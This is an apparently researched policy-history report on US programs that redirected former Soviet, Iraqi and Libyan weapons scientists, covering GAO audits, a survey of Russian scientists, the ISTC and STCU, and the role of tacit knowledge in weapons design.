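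The science centers did best. The GAO found that they followed their own monitoring rules in all 35 projects it checked, and most of the recorded irregularities were small. The worst case the Kyiv center could recall was a scientist who billed a project for days he spent in the hospital, and he paid the money back. Pentagon auditors found that some scientists had entered the budgeted hours on their timesheets instead of the hours they worked, but these scientists had usually worked more than they claimed. At one Russian institute, some scientists on two projects could not provide enough evidence that they had worked all the hours they charged for, so the State Department stopped funding new projects there until the problem was resolved.

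By the end of 2000, about 9,700 senior weapons scientists had worked on American-funded projects at the two centers. The GAO estimated this was 12 to 32 percent of the people the program was meant to reach. The State Department thought all the funders together had reached about half, but cited only "anecdotal evidence".

### Were they weapons scientists?

For its 2007 audit, *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the GAO obtained complete pay records for 97 IPP projects, which had paid 6,453 people. To be paid, each person had to state their weapons experience on a form, and 3,472 of them, or 54 percent, claimed none. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid out, an average of about $2,900 each, compared with about $5,000 for those who claimed experience. The department's guidance required at least 60 percent of a project's participants to have weapons experience from before 1991, but 58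 of the 97 projects did not meet that requirement.

Many participants were also too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The records included 972 people born in 1970 or later, who were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed. They received about $3.6 million.

Part of the trouble was that no one was clearly responsible for checking participants' backgrounds. The department described eight to ten stages of review, but staff at five national laboratories told the GAO that they didn't have the time or means to verify anyone's background and that this was the department's responsibility. The organizations that sent out the payments also did little checking. The ISTC said that the Russian government would not supply scientists' résumés, and three officials from the American laboratories said that Russian law forbade asking participants about their backgrounds.

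Teams also changed after approval. One project to find new biologically active compounds listed 27 people in its proposal but paid 152. Another, to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine, paid 24 people, only five of whom had been on the list the department reviewed. An American laboratory official was confident that one Russian institute had worked on biological weapons. When the auditors visited in July 2007, the leader of the project there told them the institute never had, and the department canceled the project that month.

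In a reply printed with the 2007 audit, the Energy Department disputed the finding about weapons experience. It said that financial information on all its projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and that those participants had received most of the money. It also argued that American agencies gave little weight to what institute staff said about weapons when asked directly. The laboratory in charge of one project had made the same argument about a 2005 Pentagon audit, which found that 90 percent of the people on the project had no weapons background. The laboratory insisted that the auditors were "just plain wrong" because the Russians were under orders not to discuss that background.

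Secrecy probably led some people to hide their weapons experience. But every team had a strong incentive to claim it, since a project needed enough weapons scientists to qualify, so secrecy seems unlikely to explain why 58 of the 97 projects fell short. The 54 percent figure may not hold for the whole program, because the GAO's auditors picked projects by judgment and were then left with those that had usable records.

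The presence of young scientists is easier to defend. The department replied that projects sometimes needed them to succeed, and that successful projects attracted the older weapons experts. Officials at Lawrence Livermore, one of the American weapons laboratories, told the GAO that weapons expertise passes from one generation to the next, so a program that ignored the young would miss people who would later have that expertise. However, officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes said they used the money to recruit and keep young people. Some of these might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or Western Europe, which would have been a loss for the institutes but not a proliferation risk.

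### Did they leave weapons work?

Many of the scientists the programs paid did not stop working on weapons, and most of the programs' rules did not require them to. In 1999 the GAO found that some people paid by the IPP were still working on Russian weapons of mass destruction. It recommended that the department clarify whether such people were eligible (the recommendation is in the list that accompanies Biden's *Maintaining the Proliferation Fight In the Former Soviet Union*). Congress then restricted the IPP's payments, but the restrictions did not cover people still working on nuclear weapons. At the Nuclear Cities Initiative, Russian officials told the GAO that most of the scientists who received program money were still in Russia's weapons program and drew a government salary for it. The science centers' contracts also allowed scientists to keep working on weapons while receiving program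 money.

The department's claims looked weakest on the private jobs the IPP was supposed to create. It reported that 50 projects had led to 32 commercial successes, which had created or supported 2,790 jobs. The GAO reviewed 48 of those projects and could not confirm many of the jobs. The department had not checked the survey answers it used to calculate the total. An official at one large American company said he had calculated his jobs figure by dividing the company's spending at Russian and Ukrainian institutes by the average salary of an engineer in its Moscow office.

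Another company claimed 250 jobs at two Russian institutes, but when the auditors visited one institute, production had not started and no scientists had moved over to it. A thorium fuel project supposedly accounted for 510 jobs. More than 400 of these had depended on a separate Energy Department contract, and when the auditors asked, at most 12 people were still doing related work.

The department had reported that 350 people at one institute, which made radioisotopes, had jobs from the projects, but staff there told the auditors that the number was at most 160, mostly in part-time jobs. The department replied that the auditors had turned down further documents, including figures for partner institutes, and that it had since confirmed the original number. It may have been right about that institute. But even if all 2,790 jobs existed, 898 of them were part-time, and the program had by then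 spent about $309 million, or about $111,000 a job, although that money also paid for years of short-term salaries.

The department's best reply was that only one of the 27 institutes the auditors visited still did weapons work, so it made no sense for critics to demand that scientists cut ties with their institutes. If that is right, most IPP recipients had left weapons work by 2007. But it is not clear that the IPP caused this, because the Russian and Ukrainian governments had stopped paying for much of the old work before the program began.

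Political scientist Sharon Weiner studied four of the American programs and reached a similar conclusion in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (2011). She estimates that the United States spent more than $1.2 billion through 2008 to keep weapons expertise from spreading out of the former Soviet states. The programs paid temporary salaries to thousands of scientists, which for some institutes was "the difference between life and death", but few of the efforts to create permanent jobs or convert institutes succeeded. Weiner mostly blames the three American departments involved, which defined the task and measured success to suit their own needs. She argues that the programs would have fallen short even with more money and full Russian cooperation.

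The Energy Department planned for the IPP to have 17,000 weapons scientists a year in grants or private jobs by 2015, a target based on a 1991 estimate that 60,000 experts were at risk. In 2006 it accepted a newer estimate of about 35,000, but the GAO found that it kept the old target. It also had no plan for ending the program. The State Department had begun to "graduate" institutes that paid their staff regularly and could attract other money, but the Energy Department was still funding 35 projects at 17 of those institutes and had started new work in Iraq and Libya. It rejected the GAO's call to reassess the whole program, saying it had already done so, but conceded that it should think harder about how to leave Russia.

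The IPP was also slow to pay scientists. In September 2007 it had about $30 million unspent, more than its $28 million appropriation for that year. Scientists at 9 of the 22 institutes told the GAO that they had waited between three months and a year to be paid. These delays were arguably a worse failing than the job counts, because the program was meant to help people before they became desperate enough to sell secrets.

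### The charge of subsidizing weapons institutes

Some critics took the 1999 audit as evidence that Americans were paying to keep Russian weapons laboratories open. *Subsidizing Russia’s nuclear scientists* (1999), an opinion piece, stressed the GAO's finding that the Energy Department did not ask Russian institutes for receipts. Leonard Spector, a department official, replied that the programs' administrators had been particularly alert to such conflicts, the Jamestown Foundation reported at the time.

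The critics had a point about the institutes, since officials at three of them told the GAO that the IPP had kept their laboratory or institute from shutting down. Biden quoted this as a success. He asked readers to imagine what would happen if the nuclear experts at Arzamas-16 or Chelyabinsk-70 all had to look for work at once. He also defended paying people who still worked on weapons, arguing that a scientist good enough for the Russian defense establishment to keep might be the person to worry about if it could pay him only half-time.

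Whether the grants were a subsidy depends on what would have happened without them. If an institute would have closed, the money preserved a weapons team that Russia could use again, but it also kept several hundred experts from offering their skills to other buyers. If Moscow would have kept the institute open anyway, the grants freed Russian money for other uses, possibly weapons. For nuclear weapons, the United States could reasonably accept either outcome, since Russia already had thousands of warheads and a few more paid designers would have made little difference. That reasoning did not apply to biological weapons, because any offensive work on them would have violated a treaty.

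The GAO also worried in 1999 that nine of the 72 nuclear projects it reviewed might hand over militarily useful technology. Biden went through the six that it described. One involved an anti-corrosion aircraft coating that Los Alamos had sent to a Russian institute for testing, although Russia already used similar technology on some of its aircraft. Two others, at Chelyabinsk-70, concerned jet engine parts. General Electric was investing in them, and according to the Energy Department the Russians were more interested in making better car wheels. Biden argued persuasively that almost anything a weapons scientist does well has some military use, and that a program that ruled out materials science would have little to offer a bomb designer.

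The more damaging version of the charge, about Iran, came almost a decade later. Some of the institutes in the IPP were also supplying technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant that Russia was building at Bushehr. At a House hearing in February 2008, Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman said the program was not helping Iran's nuclear program, because scientists were paid only when they delivered a product. Asked whether American money went toward an institute's overhead or toward particular contracts, he said he did not know, according to Arnaudo, in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*. Bushehr was a civilian plant, and nobody at the hearing showed that American money had reached it. But the program existed to keep nuclear expertise out of Iran, and after 14 years its managers could not trace the money well enough to tell whether any had gone to Bushehr.

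### What scientists said they would do

Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, used a survey to try to find out whether grants changed scientists' minds about selling knowledge, which audits of pay records cannot show. As far as Ball knew, it was the first survey to systematically compare participants in the American programs with nonparticipants.

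*Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) describes the survey, in which a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes and university departments between November 2002 and January 2003. The ISTC supplied lists of people who had applied for its grants, successfully or not, and the researchers drew names from these at random before the interviews began. At each institute, the interviewers then added a random selection of colleagues who had never applied. The researchers deliberately included more applicants than an ordinary random sample would, and weighted the answers to correct for this. Each respondent received $10, and only 7.4 percent of those contacted refused.

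The questionnaire covered income, morale, grant applications, emigration and a scientist's duties to society. One of the things it measured was whether respondents would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Ball presented the results in a lecture in December 2004, and the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarizes them:

| Group | Share who would consider it |
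|---|---|
| All respondents | 21% |
| Received a Western grant | 12% |
| Never applied, or applied and received nothing | 25% |

About half of the respondents had received a Western grant, and with around 300 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 13 percentage points. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less likely to consider such a move. Experience of weapons research made no difference. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, and 61 percent said that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with nonmilitary uses.

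Russian grants had no such effect, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2005), a conference version of the study. This suggests that income alone does not explain the gap, though Russian grants tended to be small, so the amount may still have mattered. The National Research Council may also have been right that contact with Western colleagues changed how scientists saw their future. Or perhaps Western funders picked scientists who already had better options than working for North Korea.

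The findings about age complicate the dispute over the IPP's young participants. Italian officials had planned their European program for the closed cities around older scientists, who they thought posed the greater risk, but the survey found that older scientists were less willing to leave than younger ones. Both can be true, because the older scientists had more knowledge to sell. Ideally, a program would look for people who had valuable knowledge and were also willing to leave.

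Ball concluded that "the programs work". Ball and Gerber (2005) also judged them successful overall in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, but warned that a fifth of respondents would still consider moving to a rogue state. The results favor the programs, but there are several reasons to be cautious.

The abstract of the 2005 article describes the respondents as "Russian WMD scientists", but the survey missed most of the scientists who the programs' funders feared would spread weapons knowledge. The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey took place at "open" ones, which did civilian research alongside some military work. A 2004 survey reached 600 scientists at 11 closed biological institutes, but the institutes' own employees had to conduct the interviews, so the respondents were not anonymous. Gerber and Ball left those answers out of their 2008 analysis.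 Every institute in the main survey had received some ISTC money. If directors shared the benefit among their staff, as they could by adjusting salaries, the comparison group also benefited, and the survey may understate the effect.

The survey also missed anyone who had already left. Interviewers replaced 130 people on their original lists because they were working abroad or far away, and another 83 because they had left the institute. Most had probably gone somewhere harmless, but a scientist who had taken a job in Iran would have been in one of those groups.

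Scientists who said they would consider a job in Syria might not have taken one, and the job need not have involved weapons, so their answers may overstate the danger. The answers may also understate it, because some people will not admit that they would consider such a job. Interviewers told respondents that the study was meant to evaluate Western programs that supported Russian science. This gave grant holders a reason to answer reassuringly that other respondents didn't have, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups.

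The ISTC chose projects partly on scientific merit, and the scientists it funded may already have been more ambitious than their colleagues, spoken better English or known people in the West. The best available check would be to compare them with applicants who were turned down, since both groups wanted Western money. The survey included only about 72 rejected applicants, and Ball's lecture combined them with the much larger group who had never applied.

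For an earlier study, the same researchers held four discussion groups in 2002 with physicists who had received ISTC grants. Two of the groups rejected the idea that scientists are responsible for how others use their work, and one of these compared a scientist to a "prostitute" who does whatever the client pays for. Four groups are too few to generalize from, and most respondents to the later survey did feel such a responsibility. But the remark shows that scientists could accept a Western grant without sharing its purpose.

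The government had little other evidence. A 2004 White House review, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, rated the State Department's program "Moderately Effective". The program scored 100 percent for both purpose and planning but 60 percent for results. The improvements planned for 2005, more than a decade after the first grants, included reviewing ways to track the program's effect on scientists' attitudes.

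### Why the missing exodus proves little

The mass departure of scientists feared in 1992 never came, but redirection is only one possible explanation. Most Russians did not want to move their families to Iran or North Korea, the law let the authorities keep people who knew secrets in the country, and many scientists felt a duty to serve Russia. The economy also recovered, growing by about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes the GAO visited said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of anyone leaving for a country of concern.

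The timing also does not fit well with the idea that the programs kept weapons knowledge from spreading. Some institute directors told the GAO that about half of their staff had left within two years of the Soviet collapse, though most of these were junior scientists, technicians and support staff. The ISTC had not yet approved any projects by then. American-funded projects at the centers employed only 114 senior scientists in 1994 and 333 in 1995. Other governments were paying more, but most weapons scientists still went through the worst years without a foreign grant, and analysts found few who had sold their skills.

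The State Department's own estimate supports the same conclusion. If the funders had reached about half of the senior weapons scientists by 2001, the other half had received nothing, yet there was no known exodus among them. The funders may have picked the institutes where the danger was greatest, so that the scientists they passed over were never likely to leave. In that case the programs could still have reduced the risk, but nobody had the data to test this explanation.

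The programs may have done more good later in the decade. Russia's financial crisis of 1998 cut off wages again, and that November 3,000 workers in Snezhinsk protested over missed pay. By then the American-funded projects were large enough to make a difference, involving 5,187 senior scientists that year and 6,824 the next. Without the projects, some of these scientists would plausibly have listened to an Iranian offer.

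Measuring the grants' effect would have required following similar scientists with and without grants. The State Department could have started with the 61 proposals that met its criteria in March 2001 but that it could not afford to fund. Those teams were not identical to the funded ones, because officials had not chosen at random, but they were much more similar to them than the average Russian physicist was. Checking a few years later where the members of both groups worked, and for whom, would have cost very little compared with the grants.

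Even that study might have found no effect, because the programs were meant to prevent something so rare. If one weapons designer in a thousand would have sold his knowledge, and grants cut that risk in half, then paying 10,000 designers would have prevented five sales. Neither a survey of 600 people nor an audit of pay records could detect such a difference, yet preventing five sales might have justified the $1.2 billion.

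## What happened when the approach was tried elsewhere and when Russia left?

The United States also tried redirection in Iraq and Libya while it was still paying scientists in Russia. As in Russia, neither program produced a controlled comparison. But conditions in the two countries were so different that the results, together with Russia's departure from the ISTC, give a fair idea of what the approach needed.

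### Iraq

Richard Boucher (2003), the State Department's spokesman, announced the Iraqi program that December in *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts*. The program was meant to keep scientists from helping "countries of concern" and to employ them in rebuilding Iraq. The Washington Times (2003) reported a budget of $2 million for the first six months and up to $20 million after that. Boucher thought "hundreds" of Iraqis might be eligible, while other estimates were in the thousands.

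Alexander Dehgan, a biologist and lawyer on loan to the State Department, set up the program's science center in Baghdad in the first half of 2004. He described the work that August in an interview for the United States Institute of Peace's *Iraq Experience Project* (2004). The state companies that made Iraq's weapons had employed 40,000 people, and he estimated that about 500 were scientists worth reaching. The Iraq Survey Group, the intelligence team searching for Iraq's weapons, at first refused to share its information, so Dehgan's team used a survey of decades of Iraqi scientific publications to look for authors whose fields had military uses. He began by hiring 50 people to advise Iraqi ministries.

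The American occupation authority's ban on senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party was a serious obstacle. Some of the most important weapons scientists had belonged to the party, and the ban had helped leave them without a salary. They told Dehgan that Iranians had approached them. He could hire them only because his money came from the State Department and not from the occupation authority.

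Dehgan also wanted the center to be an intergovernmental organization like the ISTC, partly to make it less of a target. The State Department's lawyers rejected the idea, then recommended it six months later, when the occupation authority no longer existed. In the meantime, the scientists had signed individual contracts with the US government, and insurgents were killing people who worked with Americans.

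*Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*, by Hunter and Salama, collects some of the evidence on that danger. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group until January 2004, said that one scientist was killed immediately after talking to his team and that another was shot six times and survived. The Iraqi higher education ministry counted 146 university professors murdered in the two years to September 2005. Some of them taught Arabic or history, so the killers were not targeting only weapons scientists. Scientists also had reason to fear American forces, who held the biologist Huda Ammash without charge from May 2003 to December 2005, and many of her colleagues hid from the government that wanted to hire them. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, argued that the program should help scientists leave Iraq, the opposite of what the ISTC did in Russia.

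There was also little civilian work to offer. Looters had stripped the universities and laboratories, and before the war the state had directed almost all research. United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005) reported that, in January 2005, the State Department said about 120 former weapons scientists were working in other fields. Four years later, the program had reached only slightly more than 140 people, according to a leaked State Department cable, *Transition of the Iraq Scientist Engagement Program (ISEP)* (2009). Its members used the Baghdad center mainly to collect their monthly stipends. The department planned to stop the stipends and close the center by March 2010. It would then pay for conferences, training and projects, and would include younger scientists who had never worked on weapons.

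The State Department spent $31 million on Iraq and Libya together through fiscal year 2010, including about $8 million on Libya, according to the Congressional Research Service. That leaves roughly $23 million for Iraq, or about $160,000 for each of the 140 people. By 2001, the two science centers had spent about a tenth as much per senior weapons scientist. The comparison is rough, but the cable shows where some of the money went. The program had rented a villa in the protected zone for about $216,000 a year, and the embassy's security office would not let contractors use it.

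The Energy Department ran a cheaper effort alongside, mostly through Sandia National Laboratories. It reached more than 200 Iraqis, 60 percent of them former weapons staff, for about $7 million between 2006 and 2012. *Middle East & North Africa Science & Technology Engagement Program* (Betsill, 2011) lists one-year research grants of $15,000 to $50,000. Scientists studied radioactive contamination in Baghdad's watershed and bred salt-tolerant wheat. Sandia officials told the GAO that most of the projects had no commercial potential, so they were unlikely to lead to lasting jobs.

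Experts disagreed about whether Iraqi scientists were a danger. John Bolton, then the State Department's arms control chief, called them the biggest remaining threat from Iraq's weapons program. Kay and Scott Ritter, another former inspector, thought the scientists' knowledge was too dated to matter. Kay argued that anyone who wanted nuclear technology would do better to go to the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. He was probably right about nuclear weapons, but Dehgan thought the Iraqis had made real progress on missiles, and Iran may have been interested in those.

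### Libya

Libya agreed to give up its weapons programs in December 2003, and American and British officials designed a redirection program together. The Energy Department estimated that about 200 Libyan scientists had dangerous knowledge. The Libyan government said it would keep paying them, so the Americans concentrated on converting facilities, above all the nuclear research center at Tajura, whose scientists moved into desalination and water chemistry.

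Very little of the Energy Department's money for projects in Libya reached the country. By May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on five projects there, all but $24,000 of which went to its own laboratories. The laboratories' share was 97 percent, although Congress had limited it to 35 percent for the IPP. The GAO also criticized the department for expanding into Iraq and Libya without explicit authority.

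The 2011 civil war interrupted the program, which spent nothing that fiscal year, when Libyan scientists were probably least sure of being paid. Robert Joseph, who had negotiated the end of Libya's nuclear program, warned that its experts could be useful to Syria. Specialists in the region told Badr, a reporter for the news site SciDev.Net, that there was little to fear. One said the nuclear program had never employed more than 20 scientists. Robert Kelley, a former inspector who had visited the sites, said the Libyans had worked only on centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and lacked the knowledge of explosives that a bomb requires. The State Department resumed work on a small scale in 2012, spending about $240,000 that year and $484,000 the next.

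### When did an institute stop needing help?

Meanwhile, the State Department was looking for a way to end its funding in Russia. In 2003 the science centers surveyed the finances of the institutes they supported, and the department began to "graduate" the healthier ones from ordinary project funding, based on factors such as whether they paid staff regularly and had outside money.

The White House's *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment* gives yearly figures:

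| Year | Institutes in US-funded projects | Institutes graduated |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 363 | 0 |
| 2003 | 430 | 16 |
| 2004 | 460 | 24 |
| 2005 | 469 | 27 |
| 2006 | 473 | 31 |

The graduation figures are probably running totals, since the assessment describes a target of "several each year". If so, only about 7 percent of the institutes had graduated by 2006. The department put the cost of making one institute self-sufficient at about $806,000 in 2005. To help more institutes, it began paying for business training and equipment through the ISTC, but only two of the 17 projects in that scheme were complete by July 2007.

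Testing an institute's finances made sense if poverty was the main danger, and it was much easier than judging hundreds of individuals. The Kurchatov Institute, a large nuclear research center in Moscow, graduated in 2003, and an ISTC official agreed that it was well off. The Energy Department still funded six new projects later at the institute and a spin-off company, arguing that the recovery was uneven and that foreign recruiters might still target particular people. The argument had some merit, because a solvent institute can have a retired or disgruntled specialist whom a foreign government would want to hire. But the department had no better test of its own, and the White House assessment found that the State Department needed to do more to show that scientists stayed in peaceful work.

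Glenn Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, describes in *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds* a case that an institute's accounts would not have revealed. He writes that a physicist connected with one of Russia's two weapon design centers gave lectures in Iran in the 1990s. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that the lectures had covered material relevant to setting off a nuclear explosion. The physicist replied that he had taught only basic physics. He had applied for an ISTC grant in the mid-1990s, and reviewers approved his proposal, but no government considered it important enough to fund.

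### Russia leaves the ISTC

On August 11, 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the ISTC. Russian officials had been saying for years that the work was finished. In September 2006, the deputy head of the atomic energy agency said that Russia no longer needed American assistance and found it easier to pay for nuclear security itself.

The center still had about 350 projects in Russia, worth some $155 million, and for nine months nobody knew whether they could continue. In June 2011 Russia agreed to let them finish, and the following month it gave notice that it would leave in 2015. After the decree, the center cut its staff to 118, from a peak of 253. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2013. According to NTI's chronology, the Moscow office closed in July 2015 and the center moved to Astana. That December, Kazakhstan formally became the host under a new agreement.

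The simplest reason Russia left was that it no longer needed the money. It held almost $500 billion in currency reserves, and its leaders found foreign aid an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s. Sergei Kislyak, who had negotiated the center's founding and was now ambassador in Washington, said that "the mission has been accomplished", according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011).

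Concerns about secrecy also mattered. Lisa Bergstrom writes in WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* that Russian officials and security agencies had long complained about the center's tax-free status and feared military and commercial espionage. Members of parliament had raised similar objections in 1993, when the country was too poor to act on them. Kevin Ryan, a retired American general, told The Moscow Times that the FBI had comparable worries about American scientists.

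Bergstrom gives two further reasons. The atomic energy ministry, which had coordinated Russia's part in the ISTC, had become Rosatom, a state corporation that competed with companies from the donor countries to sell reactors abroad. Russian scientists, who mostly wanted the center to stay, had also lost their political influence. In 1986 half of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, had worked as scientists or engineers. By 2011 many of the most powerful politicians were veterans of the security services.

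Schweitzer accepted that Russia had recovered, but objected that leaving the ISTC would revive foreign fears about leaks and cut Russian scientists off from their colleagues abroad. Many Russian scientists wanted to keep the center for its research, but he thought this argument strayed too far from the center's original purpose to persuade anyone. He also argued that people were wrong to expect the ISTC to prevent proliferation. Only the Russian government could do that, through security and policing, while the center could only make scientists less tempted to sell their knowledge.

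Adriaan van der Meer, the center's director at the time, said it would be "very silly" to destroy an investment of over $1 billion. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, thought the center's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good the center did. Ryan answered that Russian institutes were much less of a threat than those of Iran or North Korea, since the United States and Russia were "not on the verge of war". That view was reasonable in 2011 but became harder to defend after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

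By the time of the decree, Washington and Moscow largely agreed that Russian scientists no longer needed the money, since the State Department had been graduating their institutes from aid for seven years. They disagreed about whether regular contact with the institutes was worth keeping, and once Russia could pay its own scientists, the donors had little to offer in return for that contact.

### The two centers since then

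From Astana, the ISTC has mostly organized training and security projects, many of them with European Union money. In 2017 it started a biosafety project in Central Asia and met experts from eleven African countries to plan work on radiological security. In 2019 it helped plan an exercise in Lebanon to prepare for terrorism using chemical, biological or nuclear materials. Most of these countries never had a weapons program, so the center now does relatively little of the work governments founded it to do.

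The STCU in Kyiv stayed closer to the original model, but by 2015 it too had loosened its rules, requiring former weapons scientists to make up only 30 to 50 percent of a project's staff because so many had retired. Over three decades the center has allocated more than $470 million to nearly 2,400 projects, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists*.

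The Russian invasion displaced Ukrainian researchers, giving the center a new group of people to help. The war also made the center a target of propaganda. In 2022 Russia's defense ministry accused it of distributing grants for Pentagon research on biological weapons. The center and Western governments denied the accusation. In September 2025 the center's board met in Chisinau, Moldova, with American representatives present, and approved $16.2 million for the year. It also approved a research program led by the US National Science Foundation.

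By then the American government was reconsidering its membership. In February 2025 President Trump had ordered a review of every international organization the United States belonged to. On January 7, 2026, he directed agencies to withdraw from 66 of them "as soon as possible", including the STCU. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), gives no reason specific to the center. The ISTC was not on the list, but the review was still going on.

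The STCU's founding agreement requires six months' notice, so if the United States gave notice promptly, its withdrawal would have taken effect around the middle of 2026. The European Union still funds the center, but the center is losing one of its two main donors while many Ukrainian scientists are out of work or far from their laboratories. Euromaidan Press argues that this revives the 1991 fear that scientists would sell weapons knowledge, though it cites no scientist who has done so. Ukraine's government still wants the program, and Ukrainian scientists arguably need it more than at any time since the 1990s.

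### What the approach needed

In the 1990s redirection in Russia rested on four conditions, and none of the later cases met all of them.

| Condition | Russia, 1990s | Iraq after 2003 | Libya after 2004 | Russia by 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in need | Yes, with wages months late | Yes, some barred from state jobs | No, the state paid them | Mostly no |
| Consenting host government | Yes, with a veto over projects | Under occupation, then weak | Yes, until the civil war | No |
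| Cheap labor | Yes, $20 to $22 a day | No, about $160,000 a person in all | Hardly relevant, as few needed pay | Less so as state funding rose |
| Foreign access to institutes | Partial | Open but dangerous | Yes, mainly at Tajura | Shrinking |

The donors had influence because the scientists needed money. A scientist with a regular salary had much less reason to accept foreign auditors and a new line of research. Wages were low enough that a modest budget could reach tens of thousands of people, which mattered because nobody could tell which of them might sell their knowledge. Inspections let the funders check that the work was real, but both the inspections and the tax exemption depended on the host government's consent.

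Iraq showed that redirection also needs a place for people to do civilian work. Dehgan thought the lack of one was the main difference from the Soviet case, where the laboratories were intact and whole cities had grown up around them. The ISTC could give a grant to an institute that already had a building, equipment and a director. In Baghdad, Dehgan had to find a house, buy a generator and carry cash across the border from Kuwait.

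These conditions rarely occur together. A government that cannot pay its weapons scientists may also be unable to protect them or keep their laboratories open, as in Iraq. A government that can do both can probably also pay them, so it has little reason to let foreigners in. In the mid-1990s Russia was poor enough to accept the money and organized enough to keep its institutes running. This combination lasted from the ISTC's first grants in 1994 until the mid-2000s, when Russian officials began saying they could manage without the money.

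## Why does building a weapon take people as well as documents?

Paying a weapons scientist to stay in the country makes sense only if a foreign buyer needs the scientist. If blueprints were enough, governments would have done better to spend the money on securing them. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that after the Second World War many people believed the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, replied that stolen blueprints might give another country some basic facts, but that passing on the understanding behind them was much harder.

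The knowledge that blueprints leave out is usually called tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, explains that Polanyi opposed state planning of science and argued that much of what scientists know is too personal for a government to possess. Later researchers defined the term more narrowly. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes the definition used for weapons, in which explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy, while tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly".

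### What the bomb designers said

That definition comes from two sociologists, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed more than forty current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore between 1989 and 1991. In a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they argued that nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge and that a country that stopped designing weapons for long enough would lose that knowledge. The physics would still be known, but later designers would have to reinvent much of the skill.

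By the late 1980s, a typical American weapon-design program had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, but designers said it still left out major pieces of physics. They considered a prediction of explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured result. A designer had to know which parts of the program to trust, and learned this by working beside older designers and watching predictions fail. Interviewees thought a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimate put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty, another at about seventy. One designer had tried to write the craft down in a classified textbook and had given up.

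The people who made the weapons had skills of the same kind. For one bonding process, technicians tried several instruments and found none as good as the human eye at judging when a metal surface was clean. Parts often got small scratches, and discarding or fully testing every scratched part would have cost too much, so Livermore's designers ruled on 150 to 200 such cases a month for each weapon system.

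Many of the designers had a motive for saying this, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that designers can learn their craft only through testing is a good argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem, but point out that neither the minority who favored a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge. A bigger problem for their argument is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on compact modern weapons, in which a small error can ruin the result. A newcomer would probably build a bulkier weapon that tolerates larger errors.

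The history of the first bomb is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what designers say about their own importance. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and a few younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them doing engineering that the physicists had underestimated. In 18 months they used more than 20,000 explosive castings in test firings and rejected many more. The physicists got much of their feel for how the explosion would behave from conversations with one British visitor, Geoffrey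 Taylor, who had spent his career studying fluid flow.

There is less evidence that the skill fades. The United States paused testing for three years from 1958, and veterans recalled that some senior staff left and that younger designers came to trust their calculations completely. When testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected many of their weapons. The designers had never fully understood these effects, so the episode illustrates overconfidence more than forgetting, but it does suggest that a laboratory can get worse at its job without noticing. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

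### Why recipes and strains were not enough

A biological weapons program can buy most of what it needs on the open market, because civilian laboratories use the same equipment, yet few programs have produced a weapon. To find out why, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University and a colleague interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programs. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she concluded that a program with the right information and experts could still fail, depending on how it organized and managed them. Her 2014 book of the same name compares those two programs with the ones in Iraq and South Africa and with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect.

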